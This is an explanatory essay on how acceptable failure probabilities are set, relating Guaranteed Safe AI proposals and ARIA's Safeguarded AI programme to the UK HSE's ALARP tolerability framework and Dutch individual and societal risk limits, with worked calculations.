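# Who should set the acceptable failure probability for AI systems, and by what criteria

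## What an acceptable failure probability is

An acceptable failure probability is the highest chance of failure that a regulator, an operator or a designer will allow in a system whose failure could hurt people. Engineers have long used such figures in aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and flood defence. To set one, someone has to estimate from evidence how often the system will fail. How often it should be allowed to fail is a separate decision, which depends on how much danger people should have to live with and what they get in return. As AI systems take on work in which mistakes can injure or kill, someone has to make that decision about them too.

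### A guarantee with a gap in it

Suppose an engineer proves that the probability of a system causing harm is below ε (epsilon), some small number. The proof shows that the system meets this limit, but it gives no reason to set ε at one in a million rather than one in a hundred. Testing leaves the same gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if an autonomous car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, one may infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. Driving more miles won't establish whether that failure rate is low enough.

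Their paper describes a family of methods for giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure. In the formal version, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy (the rule the AI system uses to pick its actions). The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the value is in "some permissible set".

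The definition leaves open which values are permissible. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, and that "collective deliberation" should ideally determine these criteria. They propose no procedure for that deliberation, which is reasonable in a paper about the technical side of the problem. They argue that their approach would make the choice easier to contest, because a developer who claims to meet a risk limit would have to state every assumption behind the claim, and regulators and the public could then object to the assumptions they find unacceptable.

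Dalrymple was at the time directing a similar research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), contains a rule to deploy the system if the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most *p* per cent under every plausible starting condition. Dalrymple does not give a value for *p*, which corresponds to ε. A sample specification elsewhere in the document does include a figure, requiring a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

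The figure of 1 in 10,000 is fine as an illustration of notation, but it would be hard to use in practice. The condition "somebody harmed" doesn't distinguish one injury from a million deaths. The figure also has no time period, so it could apply to an afternoon or a century.

ARIA has partly abandoned its plan to put powerful AI behind such guarantees. It had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that checks proofs of safety before the AI may operate. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped the programme's machine-learning strand because AI was advancing faster than he had expected and many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive by default. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director, and he became technical advisor. In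 the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, moved £18 million into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first field of application. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027, and its cybersecurity call was still open in September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page.

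The choice of ε remained a research question after the plan changed. Ammann lists acceptable risk levels among the choices that any specification reflects. One strand of the programme is about how groups of affected people could deliberate over such choices, and how to combine their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how the agency regulates dangers arising from work. It defines a hazard as something with the potential to do harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a specified way. A store of flammable liquid is a hazard, and the risk depends on how much liquid there is, what holds it and who works nearby. Because a regulator cares about the size of a harm as well as its chance, "risk"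 from here on means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Individual risk is the probability per year that an activity kills one particular person, often a hypothetical one, such as somebody who never leaves the house next to a chemical plant. Societal risk is the probability of accidents that kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk protects each person from bearing a disproportionate share of the danger, but it does not limit the total harm. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from TU Delft, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing somebody through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, the fault causes one death per century on average. If it sells 10 million, the fault causes an average of 100 deaths a year, even though each car is no more dangerous. These deaths are not a societal risk, because they happen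 in separate crashes, but they show why a limit that suits each individual may not suit a whole country. The same applies to any software that runs in millions of copies.

A second distinction, which HSE draws, is between tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. People live with a tolerable risk to gain some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly and keeping it under review, though individuals may still object to bearing it. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that people regard it as trivial in their daily lives, and a regulator would not usually ask for further reductions. As a guideline, HSE sets the boundary between the two at a one in a million chance of death per year. The phrase "acceptable failure probability" is therefore a little misleading, because the figure usually marks the limit of what is tolerable. A system that only just meets it may still have to become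 safer.

### Why a number needs a unit

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions two limits from established industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An aircraft that stayed in the air for all 8,760 hours of a year at the aviation limit would have roughly a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. Measured per year, the aviation limit is therefore about eleven times stricter than the nuclear one, rather than the 100,000 times stricter it appears when the units are ignored. The comparison is still loose, since the aviation limit concerns the loss of an aircraft and the nuclear limit concerns the death of a person.

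For systems that are idle most of the time, such as an emergency shutdown system, the natural unit is the demand, meaning an occasion on which the plant needs the system to act. A system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years if demands come once a decade, but the same system will fail about every three years if they come daily.

Anyone who sets a limit on an AI service's failure probability has to state whether it applies per request, per user, per year or to the whole service, because the same failure rate can mean a small risk for one user and many failures across the service. If each request has a one in a million chance of producing an answer that does serious harm, a person who makes ten requests a day has about a 1 in 270 chance of getting at least one such answer in a year. A company that handles a billion requests a day should expect a thousand of them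 daily.

A related difficulty, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss in a footnote, is that guarantees weaken over long sequences of actions. Suppose an engineer has proved that an AI system satisfies its specification relative to the world model over *n* steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and *n* is one million, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent, though the true probability may be much higher.

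### From a tolerable risk to a failure probability

Limits on risk usually concern people, while engineers need a limit on the system. The bridge between them is short. A person's risk from a system equals the probability that the system fails, multiplied by the probability that the failure kills that person. Rearranged, this gives:

acceptable failure probability = tolerable individual risk ÷ probability of death given failure

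TU Delft applies the formula to a Dutch polder, a tract of low land behind flood defences. If the tolerable individual risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and a flood would kill 1 in 10 of the people exposed to it, the acceptable flooding probability is 1 in 100,000 divided by 1 in 10, or 1 in 10,000 per year. This is ten times the tolerable risk of death because nine in ten of the people exposed would survive a flood.

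The result is a probability per year because the limit is set per year. Dividing it by the number of occasions a year on which the system could fail in the relevant way gives a probability per occasion. With 100 such occasions, 1 in 10,000 per year becomes about one in a million per occasion. If the limit covers everything that threatens a person, and several systems threaten the same person, the 1 in 100,000 has to be divided among them.

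The result then depends on the two inputs. An error in the probability of death changes the result by the same factor. If that probability is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the acceptable flooding probability rises to 1 in 1,000 per year. For floods, research on past loss of life supports the figure of 1 in 10, which TU Delft calls conservative. No single figure works for an AI system that advises on medicines, because a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose are both failures but differ enormously in how often they kill. An analyst would have to divide failures into kinds, multiply the probability of each kind by its own probability of death, and keep the sum below the limit. This is possible in principle, but it requires knowing in advance how the system can fail. The other input, the tolerable risk, comes from outside the formula.

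### Three grounds for choosing the limit

HSE describes three "pure" criteria that regulators have used, alone or in combination, to set their limits. It draws on research into regulators of health, safety and the environment.

An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it limits the risk to any individual. If an activity exceeds the limit and nobody can make it safer, the regulator rules it out, however large its benefits. HSE objects that such a rule often leads regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst-case scenarios. They then systematically overestimate risks, which alarms the public needlessly or makes safety disproportionately expensive.

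A utility-based criterion compares the cost of each additional safety measure with the harm it would prevent, both in money. A regulator can favour safety by requiring a measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. HSE objects that this criterion ignores some people's view that certain hazards are morally unacceptable. It also objects that the criterion sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently profitable activity could pass the test while exposing a few people to a very high chance of death. HSE believes that society regards some risks as too great to run at all.

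Under a technology-based criterion, a risk is low enough when the operator uses the best available controls, whether devices, procedures or ways of organising work. HSE objects that this often ignores cost, and gives the example of furniture makers who would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In a young field the criterion can also be too lax, because the best available controls may be poor. Dalrymple and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. If those bridges met the best standards of their day, they would have met a technology-based criterion. This is a real concern for AI, since methods for controlling AI systems are newer than bridge-building was then.

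The three criteria also differ in how they lead to a value of ε. A ceiling on individual risk goes directly into the conversion formula. Weighing costs against benefits yields a failure probability only after someone estimates what each further reduction would cost and what it would be worth, and the answer varies from system to system. Requiring the best available controls yields whatever failure probability those controls achieve, so ε is a result of the engineering and cannot guide it. HSE combines all three, with a ceiling at the top of the scale, a balance of costs and benefits mainly below it, and good technical practice throughout.

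### Limits that are not probabilities

Only some rules for AI are stated as probabilities. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, like the aviation figure. A capability threshold is a limit stated as something an AI model can do, such as giving useful help to somebody building a biological weapon, and is used as a proxy for risk. A red line prohibits an outcome or conduct, regardless of its probability or the benefit of allowing it.

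Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly rely on capability thresholds. Testing for a capability is easier than testing for a probability of disaster. But a capability threshold mainly indicates that a harm is possible, and it often leaves out factors outside the model, such as how many people would want to misuse it. It provides no figure for the conversion formula, and a developer who has crossed it cannot tell from it how much safer the system has to become.

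Anyone who draws a red line still has to decide what chance of crossing it by mistake is acceptable. A red line nominally sets ε to zero, but a proof can show that the probability is zero only relative to a world model, and that model may be wrong.

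## Setting limits on the risk to one person: the UK Health and Safety Executive

HSE's practice of weighing cost against risk comes from a 1949 court judgment. HSE introduced its numerical limits in the 1980s, after the chairman of an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station asked it to tell the public what level of risk it considered tolerable.

### From a coal mine to a nuclear power station

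*Edwards v National Coal Board* concerned a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. The mine's owner could escape liability by showing that preventing the collapse had not been "reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant. It held that the phrase requires less than everything physically possible. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk, and he must prove that it is. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its newer staff, still gives this passage of the judgment as the definition.

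Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes those who create risks at work responsible for protecting their employees and the public. The Act sets goals and mostly leaves employers to choose how to meet them. It qualifies many of its duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable" because nobody can guarantee absolute safety. Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE treats the two phrases as equivalent.

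Neither the judgment nor the Act put a number on tolerable risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. HSE wrote for general readers, although many experts had thought the subject too difficult for the public, on the principle that judgements about tolerability also belong to the people who bear the risk.

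HSE's nuclear document sorts risks with three tests. Some risks are so great, or their outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse them. Others are so small that no further precaution is necessary. Risks in between must be reduced to the lowest practicable level, taking account of the activity's benefits and the cost of further reduction. In 2001, after a draft drew more than 150 responses, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended this scheme from nuclear power to all work.

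### The three regions and their boundaries

HSE draws the scheme as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule the activity out unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The middle region holds tolerable risks, which the operator must assess properly, keep as low as reasonably practicable and review from time to time. The bottom region holds broadly acceptable risks. The legal duty still applies there, and an operator who could reduce a tiny risk at trivial cost should do so.

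The boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk "in the wider interest of society". The boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is one in a million per year for both groups. The upper limits look stricter per year than over a lifetime. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job, and a resident who spent 80 years at the public limit would have about a 1 in 125 chance of dying from the imposed risk.

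HSE supports the figures mainly by comparing them with risks that people already run. Its nuclear document gives 1 in 1,000 as the yearly risk of death for high-risk groups in relatively risky industries such as mining. The yearly chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime, so a risk of one in a million adds one ten-thousandth of that. Such comparisons can show that a limit is not absurd, but they can't determine exactly where it should be. HSE accepts that people demand far lower risks when others impose them than when they choose them, which is a good reason for the public limit to be stricter than the limit for workers. But this difference does not explain why the public limit should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty.

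Analysts usually compare these limits with the risk to a hypothetical person. For a nuclear site, HSE describes three such people: a child who never leaves the nearest house, somebody who regularly eats large amounts of the local food most likely to be contaminated, and somebody who stays at the worst spot throughout a radioactive release. If these three are safe enough, real people living nearby should be too. Using a hypothetical person also stops an employer from meeting the limits by replacing workers every few months, which would lower each worker's risk without making the work less dangerous.

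HSE calls all these numbers "merely guidelines", to be read with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. Such averages can hide much more dangerous individual jobs, but HSE gives two further reasons why the limits rarely determine the outcome. It derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. A hazard that puts anybody at such high risk also tends to cause public concern, which often settles whether the risk is acceptable before the limit is applied.

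Public concern can also lead to strict controls where the risk is low. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historical death rate in such activities was low, and governments normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. But public consultation showed support for licensing commercial adventure centres, and a licensing system came into force in 1996.

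HSE also considers the cost of avoiding a risk. When somebody wants to build homes near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most significant developments if a hypothetical resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission for houses that have not been built is relatively cheap, whereas making an existing plant safer can be very expensive.

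### What ALARP requires

Because so few activities come near the upper limits, most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from the ALARP duty below them. An operator must adopt any measure that would reduce the risk unless it can show that the burden of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives its staff two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

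For less obvious cases, HSE may want the risk expressed in money. It uses the value of preventing a fatality, which it set at about £1 million in 2001, following the figure the government used to appraise road schemes. This measures what people will pay for small improvements in safety. At £1 million, the average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so 100,000 people would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE stresses that the figure is not the worth of a life, nor the compensation a court might award for a death. It doubled the value for cancer, the only cause of death it believed people would pay more to prevent.

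An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop there and recommend any measure whose benefits exceed its cost. ALARP goes further, by a multiplier known as the disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that circulated among pipeline operators, expresses the test as a ratio. The operator may leave a measure out if:

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

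The weakest point in the method is deciding how large the factor should be. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its rules of thumb, which come from its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

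HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations worked with a similar scale. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since withdrawn, told them to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, also withdrawn, covered sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, such as chemical works and fuel depots. It mentions 10 as a suggested upper value, whereas the first document made 10 the minimum near the limit, and it acknowledges that nobody had settled how the factor should grow as risk rises.

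### A worked example

Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and that it will run for another 25 years. A measure that removed this danger would avoid:

1/100,000 × 20 × 25 = 0.005 expected deaths

At £1 million for each prevented fatality, that is worth £5,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, the operator would have to spend up to £50,000 on the measure. HSE's COMAH guidance put the value at about £1.65 million in 2008, which raises the two sums to £8,250 and £82,500. Today's value should be higher, because prices have risen and HSE's method also raises the value as national income per head grows. The last column below uses an illustrative round figure of £2.5 million.

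| Disproportion factor | Value of £1 million (2001) | Value of £1.65 million (2008) | Value of £2.5 million (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5,000 | £8,250 | £12,500 |
| 3 | £15,000 | £24,750 | £37,500 |
| 10 | £50,000 | £82,500 | £125,000 |

These sums are small for an industrial plant, even though the accident would kill 20 people, because the accident is so unlikely. The choice of factor matters more than the choice of value. In 2001 the operator would have had to adopt a £40,000 measure under a factor of ten, but could have refused it under a factor of three.

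The example leaves out injuries and damage, which would strengthen the case for the measure. It also leaves out discounting, which gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At HSE's current effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year for safety benefits, discounting reduces the £5,000 to about £4,100. The frequency of the explosion is a much larger source of uncertainty. HSE warned its inspectors that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which could turn the £50,000 into £5,000 or £500,000. It therefore asks operators to show how their result changes when they vary the assumptions, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP.

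HSE's example of the explosion that could kill 150 people omits the probability of the explosion, which the same arithmetic requires. At £1 million per fatality and a factor of ten, an operator has to spend £1 million only if doing so avoids at least 0.1 expected deaths, so the explosion would need at least a 1 in 1,500 chance of happening over the life of the plant. The answer is obvious only if the explosion is fairly likely.

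The operator keeps adding safeguards until the next one fails the test, and the failure probability at that point is the acceptable one for that plant. The test therefore gives engineers no fixed value for ε, and the acceptable probability can change over time. If a better safeguard becomes cheap, an operator who complied last year may have to install it this year, though HSE accepts that bringing old equipment up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable.

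### Canvey Island and the 50-death limit

A limit on individual risk may not account for the chance that one accident kills many people. Suppose 10,000 people live around a plant, and an accident there will kill 50 of them once in 5,000 years, on average. If they share the danger equally, each has a one in a million chance per year of dying in such an accident, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Yet the plant is at the limit of what HSE will tolerate under its separate criterion for accidents with many victims. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

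HSE based this limit on the risk to people living around a group of industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods, and HSE adopted it for major industrial sites.

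The criterion is therefore a precedent, based on a risk that a government has tolerated. Its great merit is that elected politicians made the original judgement in public, about a danger with known victims. But the limit is likely to be lenient, because they were judging installations that already existed. Closing them would have been costly, and by HSE's own reasoning about new housing, people may tolerate more risk from an existing plant than from a proposed one.

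HSE also says the limit applies directly only to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex, a pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. It warns that the limit may not be valid for very different types of risk, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE's COMAH guidance extended the limit from one point to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. This gives 1 in 1,000 per year for accidents killing 10 or more people and 1 in 50,000 per year for those killing 500 or more. The limit is a straight line on an FN curve, a graph of the expected frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N, if both scales are logarithmic. The guidance was less strict than the line suggests, because HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE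 asked operators to adopt low-cost measures voluntarily.

### Who decides what

Parliament created the general duty, and ministers can make more detailed regulations under it. Until 2008 they did so on proposals from the Health and Safety Commission, whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The Commission merged with HSE that year. Ministers also made the Canvey Island judgement, but they seldom decide on an individual plant. In 1992 HSE, which was then responsible for nuclear licensing, said it could make licensing decisions without interference from government departments or the industry unless a Secretary of State directed it in a specific matter.

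HSE writes the guidelines, inspects workplaces and enforces the law, but it does not normally tell an operator how safe a particular piece of equipment must be. The operator identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, chooses the safeguards and, at the most dangerous sites, sets these out in a written safety case. HSE then assesses whether the operator has shown that the risks are ALARP. For new housing near a plant, HSE advises the planning authority, which makes the decision.

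If the operator and HSE disagree about whether the operator complied with the law, a court makes the final decision. It considers all the circumstances of the case, and HSE's numerical limits are not legally binding. Someone who works for the company that runs a particular system is usually the first to set a figure for its acceptable failure probability. How well this arrangement works depends on how carefully that person uses the numbers and whether HSE has the expertise to check them.

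### Guidelines that became pass marks

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018), Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, who are safety consultants, describe many mistakes they have found when reviewing these calculations. Some companies apply simple rules in the wrong context. Some reason that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000 per year, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. This confuses individual risk, which doesn't depend on how many others share the danger, with societal risk. The consultants also found similar plants whose targets differed, sometimes by orders of magnitude, for no clear reason. They are reporting their own experience and don't say how common each mistake is.

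Neilson and Nicholls's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, a presentation by HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment and one of the same consultants, describes a different error. Some operators suggested calculating the total risk to the most exposed person and dividing it by the number of shifts or teams on the site, because any one person is there only part of the time. Dividing by five would reduce a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 without making the plant any safer.

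Neilson and Nicholls object more generally that people often misread *Reducing risks, protecting people* as guidance for industry. In *Expert guidance on risk management*, on its website, HSE likewise describes the document as a guide to how the agency makes decisions and tells readers not to treat it as a guide to making a risk assessment.

HSE is partly responsible for the confusion, because companies need criteria and it has published no other general limits on the risk of death at work. Stanley and colleagues report that operators of major-hazard sites who use their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. If so, the figures serve as pass marks in practice, whatever HSE calls them.

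Whatever the risk estimate, HSE expects every operator to follow good practice, meaning the recognised precautions for its kind of work, or to do something at least as effective. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one, however briefly anyone uses it. An operator may not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Good practice comes from regulations, official codes, standards bodies and trade associations, and HSE settles what counts through discussion with employers, trade unions and others. It does not automatically adopt the practices of the most careful firms, since a few may have chosen to do more than is reasonably practicable.

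This answer is convincing for familiar hazards. HSE assumes that the people who agreed on a precaution struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time, so a small firm does not have to weigh them again. This approach also makes it harder to avoid a precaution by adjusting an estimate. But it works only where people have enough experience of a hazard to agree on what to do about it. For a new technology, HSE tells operators to follow whatever good practice exists and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. The numbers matter most for new technologies, where the estimates have the least evidence behind them.

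Under HSE's convention, the less an analyst knows about how likely an event is, the more weight its consequences should get. Where the likelihood is highly uncertain, the analyst should assume that the event will happen. If nobody can estimate an AI system's failure rate, this convention would remove probability from the decision, and the operator would have to ask whether people could tolerate the failure itself.

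### What has changed since 2001, and AI at work

The framework has changed little. HSE still lists the 2001 document among its current guidance, with the same limits. It has withdrawn the two sets of supporting instructions for inspectors of major hazards, including their explicit scale of disproportion factors. Its general principles for cost-benefit analysis, with the rules of thumb from Sizewell B, remain on its website.

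Industry is writing some of the guidance that companies had been trying to find in HSE's document. A forum of regulators and the chemical and oil industries has drafted a guideline on assessing the risk of major accidents to people. According to CATCH (2025), an industry network that hosted a presentation of the draft, it is meant for the more than 700 British businesses covered by the COMAH regulations. Comments closed in February 2026, and Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* put publication later that year. The guideline covers how to judge whether a risk is tolerable, and it considers both deaths and serious injuries, which HSE's numerical limits leave out.

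HSE has set no separate limits for AI. In January 2026 it said that AI falls under existing health and safety law and is not an exceptional category of risk (HSE Network, *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). HSE regulates AI where it affects safety in the workplaces HSE oversees, and in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery for work. An employer who lets an AI system control a crane has the same duty to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable as one who employs a crane driver.

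That continuity is useful because the 1974 Act applies to a new machine from the day somebody switches it on. But a duty resting on good practice gives employers little direction until good practice exists. To fill this gap, HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, and it has examined the use of AI in controlling hazardous industrial processes, with support from the government's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers to take part in a survey on how they use AI tools in safety-critical work.

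Guidance is slightly more advanced for robots that share a workspace with people. HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (June 2026) announced a project with the trade body Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre to write practical guidance on using these robots safely. Once HSE recognises such guidance as good practice, an employer can follow it without first working out an acceptable failure probability for the robot. Employers who use AI for less familiar tasks will still have to justify an acceptable probability themselves, and HSE will have to judge their case with few established practices for comparison.

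## Setting limits on accidents that kill many people: the Dutch rules

Dutch governments put numerical risk limits into their planning rules, whereas HSE keeps its limits out of the law and relies mainly on the ALARP duty. For plants that handle dangerous substances, the Dutch rules limit the risk at any one home and set a limit on the FN curve that becomes stricter as the possible death toll rises. Dutch engineers also calculated how often a flood defence can be allowed to fail, using a limit for each person, a limit on disasters and an economic calculation.

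### A crowded country

The Netherlands has little room to keep homes away from dangerous industry. A 1975 proposal to bring tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour led to talk of explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the subject. Cars that ran on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) also needed a network of filling stations. Explosions at chemical works in Flixborough, England (1974) and Beek, the Netherlands (1975) did far more damage than experts had expected. Officials wanted to know how likely such accidents were as well as how bad they could be.

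One way to protect people is to plan for a severe accident and keep homes out of its reach. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, calls this an effect-based approach and gives Germany as an example. The Dutch chose a risk-based approach, which also considers each accident's probability and lets people live within reach of a disaster if it is rare enough. This saves land, but it requires someone to set a limit on the probability.

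After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government accepted that no dike could be absolutely safe and based dike heights on the probability of extreme water levels. In 1989 it presented parliament with a similar policy for industry.

Accounts differ on where the industrial limit of one in a million came from. Jongejan repeats a claim that it began in American cancer research, as a measure of negligible risk. Others trace it to the belief that industry should not endanger people more than natural hazards do. The government considered what the limits would cost before adopting them, and Jongejan sees this as circumstantial evidence that they are reasonable.

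### A binding limit and a line to justify

The limit on individual risk is one in a million per year. Analysts calculate this risk for a hypothetical person who stands unprotected at the same spot all year, then draw a contour on a map where the risk equals the limit. Under the External Safety Decree of 2004, authorities had to refuse permission for schools, hospitals or groups of houses inside the contour, and for changes to a plant that would move the contour over such buildings. For existing buildings that were less vulnerable, such as small offices, the limit was one in 100,000, with one in a million as the aim.

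This limit is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, and ten times stricter than the level at which HSE advises against most new housing.

For societal risk, the Dutch used a line on the FN curve of each site:

frequency of accidents killing N or more people ≤ 0.001 ÷ N² per year

The Dutch limit is once in 100,000 years for accidents that kill 10 or more people, and once in 10 million years for those that kill 100 or more. Officials designed it for LPG filling stations and later applied it to all sites with major hazards, including refineries. A former senior official explained that politicians had thought it politically impossible to be more lenient elsewhere.

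Unlike the limit for individuals, the line was only a reference value. According to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (2010), the competent authority, typically a municipality or province, could approve a plan that crossed the line if it gave proper reasons. The authority also had to justify any increase in societal risk that stayed below the line. Opponents could challenge the decision in court, and judges gradually clarified what counted as a proper justification.

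There is a good case for treating the two numbers differently. Fairness to each resident requires a firm limit, but whether a town should accept a small chance of a disaster depends on what it gains from the plant, and letting elected councillors weigh that works better than applying a formula. The weakness is that the councillors who give the reasons for accepting the risk may also want the building land or the jobs.

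The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, kept the binding limit of one in a million but moved the treatment of societal risk part of the way towards an effect-based approach. Its Decree on the Quality of the Living Environment introduced "attention areas", where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud from a site could endanger people even indoors. A municipality that plans for building in such an area must take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, and it can require extra protection in new buildings. It no longer has to calculate an FN curve or compare one with the old line.

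### Risk aversion as the slope of a line

Any straight limit line on an FN graph with logarithmic scales has the form C ÷ N^α, where C sets the line's height and α sets its slope. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer with the Dutch slope of 2.

The table compares the Dutch line with a line of slope 1 that allows the same frequency at 10 deaths. The last two columns give the average number of deaths per year from a plant that can have only one kind of accident and is exactly at the limit.

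| Deaths in the accident | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 (Dutch) | Average deaths per year, slope 1 | Average deaths per year, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single event has the same risk wherever it lies on a line with a slope of 1. Engineers call such a line risk-neutral, because one accident that kills a thousand people counts the same as a thousand accidents that kill one person each, and they call a steeper line risk-averse. The steeper Dutch line allows an accident that kills 1,000 people to cause only a hundredth as many deaths on average as one that kills 10.

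The lines differ in height as well as slope. HSE's criterion allows accidents that kill 50 or more people to happen 500 times as often as the Dutch line does.

The main argument for a steeper line is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. One large accident can shock a nation or leave a community unable to function, while many small accidents pass almost unnoticed. Psychologists have found that the potential for catastrophe strongly affects how people perceive a risk. These are reasons to give large accidents some extra weight, but they don't show that the slope should be 2 rather than 1.2 or 3. Extra weight can also mean preventing fewer expected deaths overall. A sufficiently risk-averse rule would prevent one expected death in a disaster rather than two in ordinary accidents, even if both options cost the same.

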